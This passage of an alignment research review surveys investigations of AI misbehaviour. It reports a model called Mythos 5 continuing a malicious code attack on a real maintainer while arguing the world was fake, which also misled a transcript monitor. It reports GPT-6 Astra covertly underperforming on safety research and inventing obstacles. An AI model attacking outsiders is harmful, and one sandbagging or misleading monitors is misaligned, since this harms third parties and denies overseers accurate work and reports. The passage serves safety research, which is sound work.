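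In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tried to answer that question for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They cut off the incident transcript when Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, and condensed it into the kind of summary that replaces a model's history on long tasks. They then added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Given the edited summary, the model either continued its task with simulated tools or answered questions about the situation.

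With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still continued the attack in all 25 samples. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, also often attacked in circumstances where they said this would cause harm, though less consistently.

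Anthropic found the same split between words and actions in a separate incident, using a different method. In Anthropic's experiment, however, a single plain statement about the real internet was enough to stop Mythos 5, which looks inconsistent with the institute's result. The momentum effect may explain the difference, since Anthropic's statement was in the latest tool output, while the institute's edits were spread over a long summary.

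Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the models whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 kinds of bad argument in the answers. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was a planted trap, although many human programmers have such files. In 12%, it argued that the date, 2026, showed that the world was fake. Every bad argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the motive is to complete the task. The one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was in fact real and people notice a bad argument more quickly when its conclusion is false.

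The reasons a model holds back from an attack may be more informative about its goal than what it says while attacking. In 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind, Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack 60% of the time, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 1% for Opus 5. When Opus 5 held back, its reasoning mostly mentioned harm or scope, whereas Mythos 5 held back mostly because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to register an account. This is consistent with Mythos 5 aiming to finish the task and giving little weight to outsiders' interests.

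Newer Claude models did much better in these scenarios, but they also suspected far more often that their alignment was being tested. The institute therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

### A pattern without an explanation

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes almost the reverse of Mythos 5 trying too hard to finish its task. GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse than it could on safety research and didn't mention it. Staff had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles.

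One transcript of this kind proves little, because models also abandon good solutions out of incompetence. OpenAI therefore gave the model matched coding tasks under two framings. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was framed as improving AI capabilities and about 10% when it was framed as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. This comparison uses only the model's behavior, but it can reveal a difference between framings that would not be visible in any single answer.

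The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. As Anthropic's July account also showed, a model's stated reasons may be the cause of its behavior or a justification that accompanies it, so the doubts don't establish that the model was acting on its conscience. OpenAI found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning but didn't find the exact cause. Its monitors had mostly missed the behavior.

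People found this tendency, which nobody had planted, by noticing something strange in the model's work and then designing a comparison to measure it. So far, they can reliably describe when the model underperforms, but they do not know what purpose the underperformance serves, if any.

### Does the evidence have to be behavioral?

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to persuade people to do anything costly, such as withdrawing a model. On this view, a suspicious reading from a deception probe or a sinister plan decoded by an interpretability tool probably won't convince the people in charge, even if the method is well tested, unless someone can also point to an action that people recognize as bad. Redwood accepts that such methods can still help investigators find incriminating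 behavior, support one interpretation of behavior over another, or let a developer take inexpensive precautions.

The Mythos 5 investigation fits this well. A company would have been unlikely to retract a public statement because 19% of NLA descriptions mentioned reality. The behavioral evidence is much easier to understand. In edited transcripts, the model admits that its target may be real and attacks anyway.

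The best reply is that behavior is becoming easier to explain away. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, but always after stating, correctly, that at least part of the environment was fake. A skeptic can say that the model would never do this to real people. Likewise, good behavior from a model that suspects it is being tested is poor evidence of good intentions. Both disputes are about what the model represents, so more behavior of the same sort won't settle them.

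Redwood grants that internal evidence could be enough if it also predicts what the model does. One could test the readings of Mythos 5 by resampling from the 44 actions where the NLA pointed to the real internet and from similar actions where it didn't, then checking whether the model's response to a warning differs between the two sets. If it did, that would justify relying more on the readings.

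### What should interpretability researchers work on?

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team proposed choosing problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well, measuring progress on concrete tasks, and trying simple methods first. The paper opens with Anthropic's work on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress evaluation awareness, which answered a practical question with a fairly simple technique.

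Much of the September assessment is pragmatic in this sense. The researchers had a specific question about one model's motives, and the most productive methods were questioning the model and editing what it had read. A complete account of Mythos 5's circuits would have helped, but nobody had one, and the company had to decide what to tell the public.

The strongest objection to the pragmatic approach is that somebody has to specify a concrete task before anyone can make progress on it, and nobody can specify an objective they haven't anticipated. Researchers using tools from more open-ended work have found things they weren't looking for, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku planning a rhyme in advance. A pragmatist can answer that a blind audit makes finding unanticipated objectives a measurable task. This is a good answer but a partial one, because somebody still has to think of the objectives to plant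 in the model.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted toward monitoring models and finding the root causes of their misbehavior. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. If training doesn't reliably carry over to new contexts, developers need to catch the failures and understand their causes.

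The Mythos 5 incident illustrates both needs. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Reasoning that misleads the model can evidently also mislead a monitor that reads it. A monitor that also had access to activations might be harder to mislead, provided activation readings become more reliable than they were here.

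Anthropic reduced biased reasoning without finding its root cause. The version of Mythos 5 trained to accept failure scored clearly better, so a developer with limited time might reasonably prefer more training of that kind to a long investigation. But the improvement was in simulated scenarios much like the ones that had already gone wrong. Without knowing the cause, it is hard to tell whether such training changes the model's goals or only teaches it to recognize one more situation in which it should stop.
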